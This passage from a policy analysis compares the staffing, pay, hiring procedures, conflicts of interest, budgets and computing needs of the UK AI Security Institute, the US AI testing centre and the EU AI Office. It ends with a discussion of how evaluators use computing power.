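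By IFP's costings, the US centre has far too few staff to cover its whole list of tasks. The four workstreams would cost $52 million a year, which would pay for about 150 people at $350,000 each, not counting leaders or support staff. By the same method, IFP's "limited" version of the centre, which would run basic tests and leave out many secondary tasks, would need nearly 60 people in total. The centre has about half that number, and the 34 posts in NIST's request would bring it roughly to the level of the limited version.

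A team of 30 experts can therefore give useful warnings about a few models and a few dangers, but it can't examine every major release for every risk on the centre's list, however talented its members are. UK AISI has enough technical staff to test most leading models in some depth, if it keeps enough of them on testing. The AI Office has less capacity than its total of 140 staff suggests, because the roughly 40 people in its safety unit must also judge what companies send them, and few of them may have the biological or chemical expertise to do so.

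## Comparing pay with industry and checking how people are hired

All three bodies recruit from the same small pool of specialists as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none can match what those companies pay. A specialist with a company offer may also be unwilling to wait several months for a government to decide, and nationality rules exclude some good candidates.

### What each body pays

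The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff more than the civil service usually does. Its August job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the salary combines a base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base, but none of the allowance, to the employee's pension. At the top level this adds about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be if the allowance were included. The £145,000 limit does not apply to senior leaders, according to The New York Times.

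Most American federal employees are paid on a scale called the General Schedule. Its highest grade, GS-15, reached $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to IFP. NIST has its own performance-related pay system, but in practice the ceiling is about the same. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a vacancy notice from February, offered $121,785 to $197,200. IFP points out that NIST could pay senior researchers more by using special authorities for senior scientific posts, or by hiring them into the "excepted service", which is outside the normal competitive system.

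The AI Office hires many of its specialists as "contract agents" in a category called Function Group IV. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's scientific service, advertised a finance job in the same category at a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, or about €53,000 to €77,000 a year.

These staff take home more than their basic pay suggests, because they pay little tax and can receive allowances for moving abroad and for children. *The AI Office is hiring* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) gives the example of a specialist with two years of experience who moves to Brussels with a partner and would take home about €4,180 a month. That would rise to €4,670 with more than five years of experience, and to €6,170 with two small children as well.

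Senior EU posts pay much better. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) put the basic salary for the Office's top scientific job at €13,500 to €15,000 a month, comparable to the British and American pay limits.

| Post | Advertised or basic pay per year | In US dollars (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most technical posts | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$195,000 |
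| US centre, technical staff in Frontier Assessment | $121,785–$197,200 | $122,000–$197,000 |
| AI Office, specialist contract agent | €53,000–€77,000 | $63,000–$91,000 |
| AI Office, Lead Scientific Adviser | €162,000–€180,000 | $192,000–$213,000 |

### What the companies pay

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily get seven-figure pay packages, and that a few get hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that many UK AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Even a $1 million package is about five times the most that UK AISI or the American centre normally offers, and about eleven times the top basic salary of an AI Office contract agent.

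These figures combine salary with equity (company shares or rights to acquire them). Neither article separates the two, so the figures don't show how far government salaries fall below company salaries alone. This matters because a government could raise salaries but has no shares to offer.

Equity can also become worth far more than it was when the employee joined. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900 billion, 225 times as much. At that valuation, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 would be worth $22.5 million, less any dilution from new share issues. Someone who left for a government job in 2023 may therefore have given up much more than their package seemed to be worth at the time, though they would have lost little if the company had failed.

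Only a handful of researchers receive the largest industry packages, so these are a poor guide to the typical gap between government and industry pay. The gap is probably also smaller for weapons inspectors and public health specialists, who have fewer offers from AI companies. Petropoulos and Reddel estimated in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that a suitable candidate for the AI Office's scientific adviser post could earn six or seven figures at a leading company. The EU salary was also six figures, so pay alone doesn't explain why the post was so hard to fill.

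### British exceptions to open competition

British government departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI came to use this rule.

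In 2024 UK AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. Its parent department argued that the team had to start quickly and that the rest of government didn't have the skills. The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments to a specified type of role without naming the people first or seeking permission for each one. In return, the institute had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews for each candidate and report regularly on whom it hired. The Commission later increased the department's allowance and extended the approach to other organisations.

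The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 people whom the institute reported between April and October 2025, all on 24-month temporary appointments. Pay Band 2 is a senior civil service level, but people can be listed for their salary as well as their rank. Several of the 15 are software or research engineers, so the institute was paying some engineers about as much as senior officials.

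The Commission does not report how long UK AISI takes to hire someone, and a week looks unlikely for most posts. For the programme manager job, candidates send a CV and a short note, have a screening interview, complete a work test at home and then have three more interviews. The successful candidate also needs security clearance, which normally requires five years of residence in the UK, but the institute can consider applicants of any nationality. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

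### American direct hiring

The US centre can also skip much of the normal hiring process. NIST has long had "direct-hire authority" for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and ExecutiveGov (2019) reported an expansion that covered senior scientific and engineering posts. Under this authority, NIST does not have to score and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. It sends everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the hiring manager.

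The February 2026 notice gave applicants 20 days to apply and asked for a CV of no more than two pages. It set no deadline for NIST's decision. Recruits must be American citizens and pass a drug test, and they normally must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office at least lets the centre hire people who live near the main AI companies without asking them to move.

Security clearance requirements make the pool of candidates much smaller for some jobs. In 2026, NIST required applicants for a cyber specialist job to hold a current top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. This rules out most people at AI companies, however skilled, though it makes sense for someone who needs classified information from the first day.

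NIST can extend appointments up to four years without a new competition, but it may first impose a one-year trial period. The job then ends after that year unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". An engineer who gives up company shares to join therefore also risks losing the government job after a year.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling investments make the government uncompetitive with industry. The think tank wants Congress to create a part-time reserve of technologists and a special authority for hiring "Highly Qualified AI Experts". The centre can already borrow staff from other agencies, or from outside the federal government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but IFP considers this too piecemeal to staff even a limited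 version of the centre. None of these routes helps while the centre isn't recruiting, and it wasn't in September 2026.

### EU contracts, tests and nationality

The AI Office hires people on several types of contract. The European Commission (2025) advertised a post for a "temporary agent" in the Office's regulation and compliance unit, on a scale from junior to fairly senior administrators. The Office also borrows officials from national governments. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024) offered an initial year in Brussels.

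Contract agents will fill most of the new enforcement jobs. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply for about 40 posts during 2027. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to up to six years in total. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, so the Commission may postpone or cancel them.

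Applicants must register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and send the AI Office a separate form. When a post becomes free, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches. It may then ask those people to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. The deadline for forms was 8 September 2026, and successful applicants could start roughly four to sixteen months later.

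Earlier rounds were slow too. After its first call in March 2024, the Office expected to hold interviews from late spring to autumn. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The Brussels Times' *'EU should recruit more staff outside the Brussels bubble'* reports that EU auditors who examined EPSO's work from 2012 to 2018 found its selection process poorly suited to small competitions for specialists. Those competitions are for permanent officials, so the finding applies only indirectly to contract agents.

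Candidates under the 2026 call must be EU citizens who know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the job. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that EU institutions can employ foreigners under certain conditions, although Transformer presents citizenship as a requirement for all Commission staff. Hiring foreigners can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as a chief economist with a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

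There is also pressure to balance EU nationalities among staff. EU institutions should recruit as widely as possible among member states but cannot reserve a post for one nationality, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. At the AI Office, the pressure seems to be at least partly formal, since the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a vacancy notice for the Office, refers to a list of underrepresented countries. However, András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that any such pressure there was probably an unspoken political wish.

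### The AI Office's vacancies and its good hires

The clearest example of the Office's difficulties is the search for a lead scientific adviser, who guides its work on testing general-purpose models. The Commission first looked among existing EU staff and found no one suitable, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. Petropoulos and Reddel had argued that an internal search would probably fail because EU institutions had so little expertise of this kind. The Commission then advertised the post externally, with a deadline of 13 December 2024. In May 2025 it had dozens of applications but had still not filled the post.

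The AI safety unit had no permanent head either. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the job had been vacant for about 18 months, since June 2024. Both posts were therefore empty when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Delescluse, the new head, had spent two decades in digital policy, so the unit still depended on others for technical leadership.

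The Commission eventually hired a scientist, Alessandro Abate. The University of Oxford announced his appointment in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* as the EU was starting to enforce key parts of the Act, so the search seems to have taken about 20 months from the application deadline. Abate is a professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. This experience is useful for judging whether a model is safe, though the announcement mentions no work at a frontier developer.

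The Office has had more success with less senior posts, recruiting 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Transformer also names three strong hires: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. The Office can evidently attract good people despite its pay and procedures, but these hires don't show whether it can attract enough of them.

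The Office can also get advice from people it could never employ full time. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can help judge difficult cases, but it can't replace staff who read companies' documents every day.

UK AISI grew faster. By August 2025 it said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. IFP's ratio of technical to support staff would suggest a much smaller total. Higher pay probably helped, as did looser rules on nationality and an exemption from much of the usual bureaucracy. London also has many more AI companies and researchers than Brussels. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that AI experts from EU countries often prefer cities such as London and Paris, or move to the United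 States for higher pay. Raising salaries would therefore solve only part of the AI Office's problem.

### Why people accept less

Part of UK AISI's attraction is work that is hard to do elsewhere. It offers recruits access to unreleased models from several developers, plenty of computing power, and direct contact with the prime minister's office. It also promises that they can publish research and pursue ideas without building a product. An engineer at Anthropic would normally see only Anthropic's unreleased models, whereas a government tester can compare several companies' models. If a developer withdrew access, the institute would also become a less attractive employer.

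Many people also believe in the mission. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told The New York Times that joining had been "expensive" but that he believed government had a role in getting the technology right. Some of his colleagues describe their time there as a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service before they can return to better-paid work. A two-year appointment suits this idea because people give up high pay for two years rather than for a whole career.

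This evidence comes from job advertisements and from people who took the jobs, so it shows that some specialists will accept a large pay cut, but not how many turned the institute down. Mission may also be a weaker attraction for the most senior posts. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, a 2026 advertisement, describes a candidate with a significant body of original research on frontier AI who can also build a large organisation and advise ministers. Few people meet that description, and AI companies want most of them too.

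### Fixed terms and retention

Short contracts make it easier to recruit people but harder to keep a team together. A body with 100 technical staff who each stay two years must hire 50 people a year to remain the same size. If they stayed four years, it would need to hire 25. Some UK AISI staff are on two-year appointments. The 15 on the Civil Service Commission's list include the institute's heads of testing and alignment and its chief information security officer. Their appointments will end in about 2027 unless they move to another type of contract.

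Turnover has some benefits in a field that changes this quickly, because new recruits bring recent knowledge of how companies build their models. It does more harm at a regulator, because an AI Office investigation could last for years and a company challenging the decision would have an advantage if the staff who knew the case had left. The Commission's six-year limit for contract agents therefore suits enforcement better than a two-year limit would, though the initial one-year contract gives a recruit little security.

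People also move between government bodies. Grosse-Holz went from UK AISI to the AI Office, while at least two AI Office employees went the other way in 2025, according to Transformer. These moves spread knowledge among governments, but they don't increase the total number of experts they employ.

### Conflicts of interest

Former company employees may still own shares in the businesses they now test. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the government and missed the later rise in its value. In the United States, the centre's recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and then every year. The AI Office's 2026 call says its posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules but gives no details.

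Even after selling their shares, testers who expect to work for a developer after a two-year appointment have a reason to avoid offending it. British MPs raised a related problem in September 2026, after Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a role at Anthropic. Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government how it would protect commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions.

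The EU has had a similar dispute. Stan (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that the Commission had made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its envoy for industrial AI weeks after the company helped to weaken the AI Act. Four civil society organisations complained, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). These cases show that disclosure and recusal don't always satisfy critics, but they are not evidence of bias at UK AISI or the AI Office, because neither Clifford nor Snabe tests models for a government.

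Recusal is especially difficult for a small team. If two of a team's five cyber specialists had come from OpenAI and had to stay out of tests of its models, only three would be left for those tests. The two excluded might also be the ones who best understood the company's systems.

People who have spent years at AI companies may also share their employers' assumptions, such as which risks deserve attention or how much testing is enough before a release. Financial disclosures would not reveal this. Petropoulos and Reddel see industry experience mainly as an advantage. They point out that the British and American institutes made hiring people from frontier companies a measure of their performance, and they call talent the main bottleneck for a body like the AI Office.

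Their case is strongest for knowledge of how companies train and run the largest models, which is hard to acquire elsewhere. It is weaker for other skills. Brauner and Abate came from research institutions, Davies joined UK AISI after university, and intelligence agencies can supply cyber experts. A government can therefore hire both former company staff and people from other backgrounds, and have the second group check the most sensitive findings. It is also somewhat reassuring that UK AISI has found safety gaps in models made by its staff's former employers. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats every company equally.

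## Comparing the budget with the cost of the work

Press reports and official announcements give very different sums for the same body. Those for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) range from £60 million to £360 million, mainly because some cover one year and others cover several. To compare bodies, one has to convert each sum into an amount per year. It also matters whether the money is a plan, a request to a legislature, an appropriation or actual spending, and whether more will follow. A body can safely spend a one-off sum on computing time, but using it to hire permanent staff is risky.

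### The British budget

The clearest yearly figures come from the research plan of DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent department. The plan gave the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years, a total of £240 million over the four years to March 2030.

The plan amounted to a 9% cut followed by a freeze. DSIT said the funding reflected activity "to maintain current operations". If inflation were 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about as much as £57 million in 2026–27. By then, the institute would probably have more models to test and a wider range of dangerous abilities to test them for.

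The £360 million that The New York Times reported in May 2026 is harder to explain. It more likely includes the institute's early years than the further £120 million that the government announced in October. Planned funding from April 2025 to March 2030 comes to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for 2023 to March 2025. If so, £360 million covers more than six years and averages about £55 million a year. Adding the £120 million to the £240 million also gives £360 million, but the newspaper published its figure five months before the October announcement.

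HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the "additional £120 million" but does not specify when the institute will receive it. If the government spreads the money over the three full financial years left in the plan, the institute will have £100 million a year, an increase of two-thirds. Over four years, it would have £90 million a year, an increase of half. If the government spent the whole sum in one year, the institute would have £180 million that year and then drop back to £60 million, which would make it hard to keep any staff it had added.

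The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. That money does not belong in a comparison of testing budgets, because the lab will use AI to detect biological threats rather than test whether AI models help people create them.

All these figures are plans. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) repeats the £240 million for future years, but its expenditure overview and financial review do not show separately what the institute spent in 2025–26. In a budget memorandum, DSIT (2026) puts AI under the same heading as broadband, the media regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator. The department's own spending under that heading was £198 million, three times the institute's planned budget, so it is a poor guide to the institute's spending.

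The institute probably spent close to its £66 million. DSIT as a whole spent 99% of its main capital budget, which includes research, and attributed a £21.3 million underspend in its AI group to a supercomputer project. But DSIT had warned that its research plans were only a guide and that it might move money between years or programmes, so the £66 million is best described as planned funding.

The AI Security Institute's spending may be harder to trace from now on because the government reorganised its departments in 2026. The institute's page on the government website now places it in the Cabinet Office, and Computer Weekly reported that other parts of DSIT were moving to different departments. Anyone looking for the institute's spending in 2026–27 will have to start with a different set of accounts.

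### The American budget

The AI Action Plan gave the US centre sixteen new tasks in July 2025, but Congress did not increase its regular budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. It appropriated up to $10 million, the same amount the centre had received in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

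The centre also accounts for a small part of the budget of its parent agency, NIST. In a letter to the congressional committees that decide on spending, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations put NIST's total appropriation at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The centre's $10 million is 18% of the AI money and about 0.5% of the total.

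The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology, also lent the centre $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Counting half in each year brings the centre's 2026 total to $15 million, the figure that both IFP and Transformer use. IFP notes that the loan predates the Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, mainly to develop tools and practices for evaluating models and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely.

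The period covered by the loan ended in September 2026. Without a larger appropriation, the centre's yearly funding falls back to $10 million, the figure in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. The $15 million figure is therefore fair for fiscal 2026 but not a reliable estimate of the centre's funding in later years.

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The expansion would pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The request would nearly triple the regular budget. A bill before the House would authorise $20 million a year. In either case, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

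### The AI Office's place in the Commission's budget

The AI Office has no budget comparable to those of the other two because it is a Commission department, and its costs are split across the EU budget. The Commission's administrative budget pays for permanent officials and their offices, while spending programmes such as Digital Europe can pay for technical contracts, outside experts and some temporary staff. Using Digital Europe's total instead would be misleading, since much of that programme supports projects elsewhere in Europe.

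If the Office paid all of its roughly 140 staff the basic salary of a specialist contract agent, its wage bill would be about €7 million to €11 million a year. IFP multiplies American salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. Applying the same multiplier to the Office's wage bill gives a rough estimate of €13 million to €19 million a year, or about $16 million to $23 million.

The true figure is probably higher, because managers and permanent officials earn more than contract agents and the estimate excludes outside contracts. The estimate also covers everything the Office does, including promoting AI adoption. By the same method, the roughly 40 people in the safety unit would cost €4 million to €6 million, less than the US centre's regular budget.

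| Body | Period | Amount per year | Type of figure | In US dollars (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2025–26 | £66 million | Plan | $89 million |
| UK AISI | 2026–27, before the October announcement | £60 million | Plan | $80 million |
| UK AISI | With the extra £120 million spread over three or four years | £90–100 million | Estimate | $121–134 million |
| US centre | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Appropriation | $10 million |
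| US centre | Fiscal 2026, with half the loan | $15 million | Appropriation and loan | $15 million |
| US centre | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Request | $27 million |
| AI Office | 2026, staff costs only | €13–19 million | Estimate | $16–23 million |

### Reconciling two published ratios

Two news reports from 2026 give different figures for the funding gap between the American centre and the British institute. In July, Transformer wrote that the institute had "almost six times" the centre's funding. In November, the Associated Press wrote on ABC News that the centre's budget was "about one-eighth" of the British one. The difference comes from the amounts each report seems to have compared, since the gap did not widen that much in four months.

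Converting the British figures into dollars requires an exchange rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026, which makes a pound worth about $1.34. At that rate, £60 million is $80.5 million and £66 million is about $88.6 million. Dividing each by the two American figures gives four possible ratios:

| | US centre at $10 million | US centre at $15 million |
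|---|---|---|
| UK AISI at £60 million (2026–27) | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| UK AISI at £66 million (2025–26) | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Transformer and the Associated Press each compared the American and British budgets without giving the British figure. Transformer put the American budget at about $15 million, and its ratio of "almost six times" closely fits the British plan for 2025–26. The Associated Press used $10 million, and its ratio of "one-eighth" closely fits the British plan for 2026–27.

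Both ratios are defensible, since America's 2026 fiscal year overlaps with half of each British year and matches neither exactly. Whether to include the loan matters more. It belongs in a comparison of what the two bodies could spend in 2026, but not in a comparison of their regular funding.

With the new British money, the institute would have £90 million to £100 million a year, 12 to 13 times the centre's $10 million. If Congress granted the full $27 million, the ratio would be between four and five.

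### What the American tasks would cost

IFP's May 2026 estimate of how much money the US centre needs, based on its four workstreams, is the most detailed available. IFP estimated that a "limited" centre would need $26 million a year and an "equipped" one, able to do every task, would need $84 million.

IFP's cost of about $350,000 per post is the top General Schedule salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8. It took the multiplier from the ratio of operating costs to salaries in NIST's own budget. Dividing the cost of each workstream by $350,000 gives the approximate number of posts that IFP had in mind for the equipped version:

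| Workstream | Yearly cost | Implied posts | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | Hiring leading researchers, running hackathons, working with the defence research agency DARPA |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Building tests for weapons risks and backdoors, writing standards for secure data centres |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Testing American and foreign models, tracking foreign AI adoption with the intelligence agencies |
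| Distributing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | Representing the US in standards bodies, helping companies protect AI secrets |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 149 | |

Building and running tests and writing standards take up almost three-quarters of this money. The last workstream, much of which involves diplomacy and help for American companies, takes a fifth. The centre could therefore do the work most relevant to oversight for less than the full sum. If the other costs are allocated in proportion, the second and third workstreams would cost about $62 million a year.

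The 149 posts don't include leaders, operations staff and other support. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts, which adds 15 to 25 people. At $350,000 per person, staff would cost between $57 million and $61 million. IFP adds 10% to this for other overheads. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing power.

These steps give a total of $74 million to $79 million, $5 million to $10 million below IFP's figure of $84 million. Extra leadership posts might account for the difference. If the same percentages are applied to IFP's figure, about $65 million would be left for staff, enough for 185 people. The equipped centre would therefore have roughly 165 to 185 staff, about six times the current number, along with $7 million a year for contracts and less than $6 million for computing.

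The centre's $10 million would cover about 12% of the estimated cost of the full list of tasks. The requested $27 million would pay for the limited version, which could do little to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect and could not write AI-specific incident response into industry standards.

### If pay doubled

The estimate is sensitive to pay, since staff account for more than three-quarters of the total. The centre may never recruit 185 specialists at ordinary federal salaries when AI companies offer several times as much. How much higher pay would add to the total depends on which other costs rise with it.

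If each salary doubled from $195,200 to $390,400 and all other costs stayed the same, 185 people would cost an extra $36 million, raising the total from $84 million to about $120 million. Doubling the whole budget, including contracts and computing, would give $168 million, but a pay rise doesn't make computers more expensive.

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's estimate | $26 million | $84 million |
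| Salaries double for 10 or 30 senior specialists respectively | $28 million | $90 million |
| Salaries double for all staff | $37 million | $120 million |
| Every cost doubles | $52 million | $168 million |

Raising pay only for the most sought-after people would be much cheaper. Doubling the salaries of 30 senior specialists would add $6 million, or 7%. IFP used a single rate for everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

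If Congress held the budget at $84 million and all salaries doubled, the centre could afford about 119 people instead of 185. That would still be four times its current staff, so the case for a larger budget does not depend on the exact salary.

### How reliable the estimate is

IFP wants the government to give the centre more money and signed the April letter asking Congress for higher funding. It based its numbers partly on conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations, who may also favour more spending on their field. These are reasons to check the estimate, which is fairly easy because IFP publishes its assumptions and a spreadsheet.

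NIST's own request provides one check on IFP's estimate of the cost per post. If the $16 million expansion pays for the 34 new posts in the agency's 2027 budget submission, each post will cost about $470,000, including associated expenses. IFP's method gives $454,000 per post, including overheads, contracts and computing. The two estimates are close but not fully independent, because IFP took its multiplier for running costs from NIST.

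The number of staff needed is less certain than the cost of each person. No formula shows that developing evaluations and standards takes 70 people rather than 40 or 100, because it depends on how thorough the tests have to be. IFP calls its staffing figures for research on backdoors and attacks conservative. It also assumes that finished tests will last for years. If the tests become obsolete sooner, the centre won't be able to move the engineers who build them to other work.

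IFP's allowance for support staff may also be too low, since only about 90 of UK AISI's roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025. Some of the non-technical staff presumably do policy work, which IFP includes in its workstreams. If the US centre needed one support post for every two other posts, it would have about 223 staff and cost $101 million a year.

The estimate may also count some of NIST's internal operating costs twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers them and IFP adds another 10% for overheads. Removing that 10% would reduce the total to about $76 million. IFP says in its summary that the centre needs "at least" $84 million, but in the appendix it gives the cost as "up to" that amount.

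The estimate leaves out the cost of staff in other departments who would help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also predates Executive Order 14409, so it includes no extra money for testing models under the order's early access scheme. The government would therefore spend more than $84 million in total on testing frontier models, even if that amount were enough for the centre itself.

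The estimate also doesn't show how quickly the centre could spend the money. If the centre added 34 people a year, the number in NIST's request, it would take four to five years to reach 165 to 185 staff, even if nobody left. If its budget suddenly rose to $84 million, the centre would probably leave much of the staffing budget unspent in the first year unless it relied more on contractors.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill on the centre, gave a similar figure at a House hearing in July 2026, saying the centre would eventually need something closer to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. But he had earlier withdrawn an amendment for that amount because it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more resources.

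A reasonable estimate for the full list of tasks is therefore $75 million to $120 million, with the upper end allowing for much higher pay or more support staff. UK AISI's mandate can't be costed in the same way because it sets no minimum number of models or tests. At IFP's cost per person, the extra £30 million to £40 million a year in British funding would pay for roughly 90 to 120 people if UK AISI spent all of it on staff and their associated costs.

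### The $850 million comparison

IFP also argues that its $84 million is modest by British standards. It calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. IFP doesn't show how it reached this figure, which looks too high.

British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion (about $1.7 trillion) a year, and US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion, about four times as much. Scaling UK AISI's $89 million by that ratio gives about $355 million. IFP's figure of $850 million would be right only if the US budget were almost ten times the British one. Scaling by the size of the two economies gives nearly $700 million, which is closer to IFP's figure, but that is a different comparison.

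Even a correct calculation would not show how much money the US centre needs. The British government pays for the health service and most schools in England, while American states, local governments, employers and households pay for much of the equivalent in the US. More importantly, the two bodies test many of the same models, and finding out whether a chatbot helps someone make anthrax does not cost four times as much when the government's budget is four times as large.

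National size does matter for some of the work. The United States has more agencies to advise and more infrastructure to protect, and it hosts most of the leading developers. It might also reasonably want to pay a larger share of the cost of work that benefits other countries. These reasons support a larger American budget, but they don't justify a particular sum. Neither does IFP's comparison with the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which shows only that the United States could afford the equipped centre.

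### Public budgets and developers' spending

Governments spend very little on testing AI compared with what companies spend on AI. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, put the leading global companies' spending at about £500 billion for 2026, according to Computer Weekly. By his estimate, that is more than £8,000 for every pound in UK AISI's planned budget of £60 million. Including the American centre's $10 million lowers the figure only to about £7,400.

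Comparing the institute's budget with AI companies' spending is a poor way to judge whether the institute is large enough. Most of that spending goes on data centres and chips, which companies use to train models and serve their customers. A tester needs access to a finished model and enough computing power to examine it, which costs far less than building the model. The cost of testing also doesn't rise in step with the cost of training. A model that costs ten times as much to train may require longer and harder tests, but not necessarily ten times as many testers.

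The comparison shows that governments cannot outspend AI companies. If Britain doubled the institute's planned budget to £120 million, the total would still be less than 0.03% of what the companies spend. The companies could match any rise in public salaries at little cost, and they can also release models faster than a government can expand its testing. A body that increased its budget in proportion to theirs would soon need more money than any legislature is likely to approve.

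As with staff numbers, a fair comparison would cover only spending on the same work, but Dixon's total doesn't separate safety testing from the companies' other spending. If a developer spent £20 million a year on safety testing, a public body with £60 million would look well funded beside that company, but less so if it had to check six such companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The full amount is more than three years of UK AISI's budget as planned before the October increase. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their stated value, since serving one more customer costs less than they charge. But if the companies stopped providing them, the lab would need public money to replace them or have to do less work.

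## Checking computing power for credible tests

The computing power a government body needs for testing depends on how many times it runs each model and how long it lets each run continue. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Every token takes some computing, so a limit on tokens effectively limits computing power.

### What evaluators use computing power for

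Much of the demand for computing power comes from repeating tests. A model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so a single run shows little. For its summer 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, or 350 attempts per model.

Long tasks use more computing power per attempt. The institute also runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute typically runs a model through it ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

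Automated red-teaming needs many short exchanges, like the thousands of prompts that UK AISI sent a chatbot in its anthrax test. Some research also requires a model's weights (its learned parameters), so that researchers can study the calculations inside the model or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so testers reach those models through an interface the developer controls. Repeated runs, long tasks and red-teaming therefore use computers the developer owns or rents. The government body needs only enough computing power for the simulated network, its own software and the records. A public supercomputer can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights.

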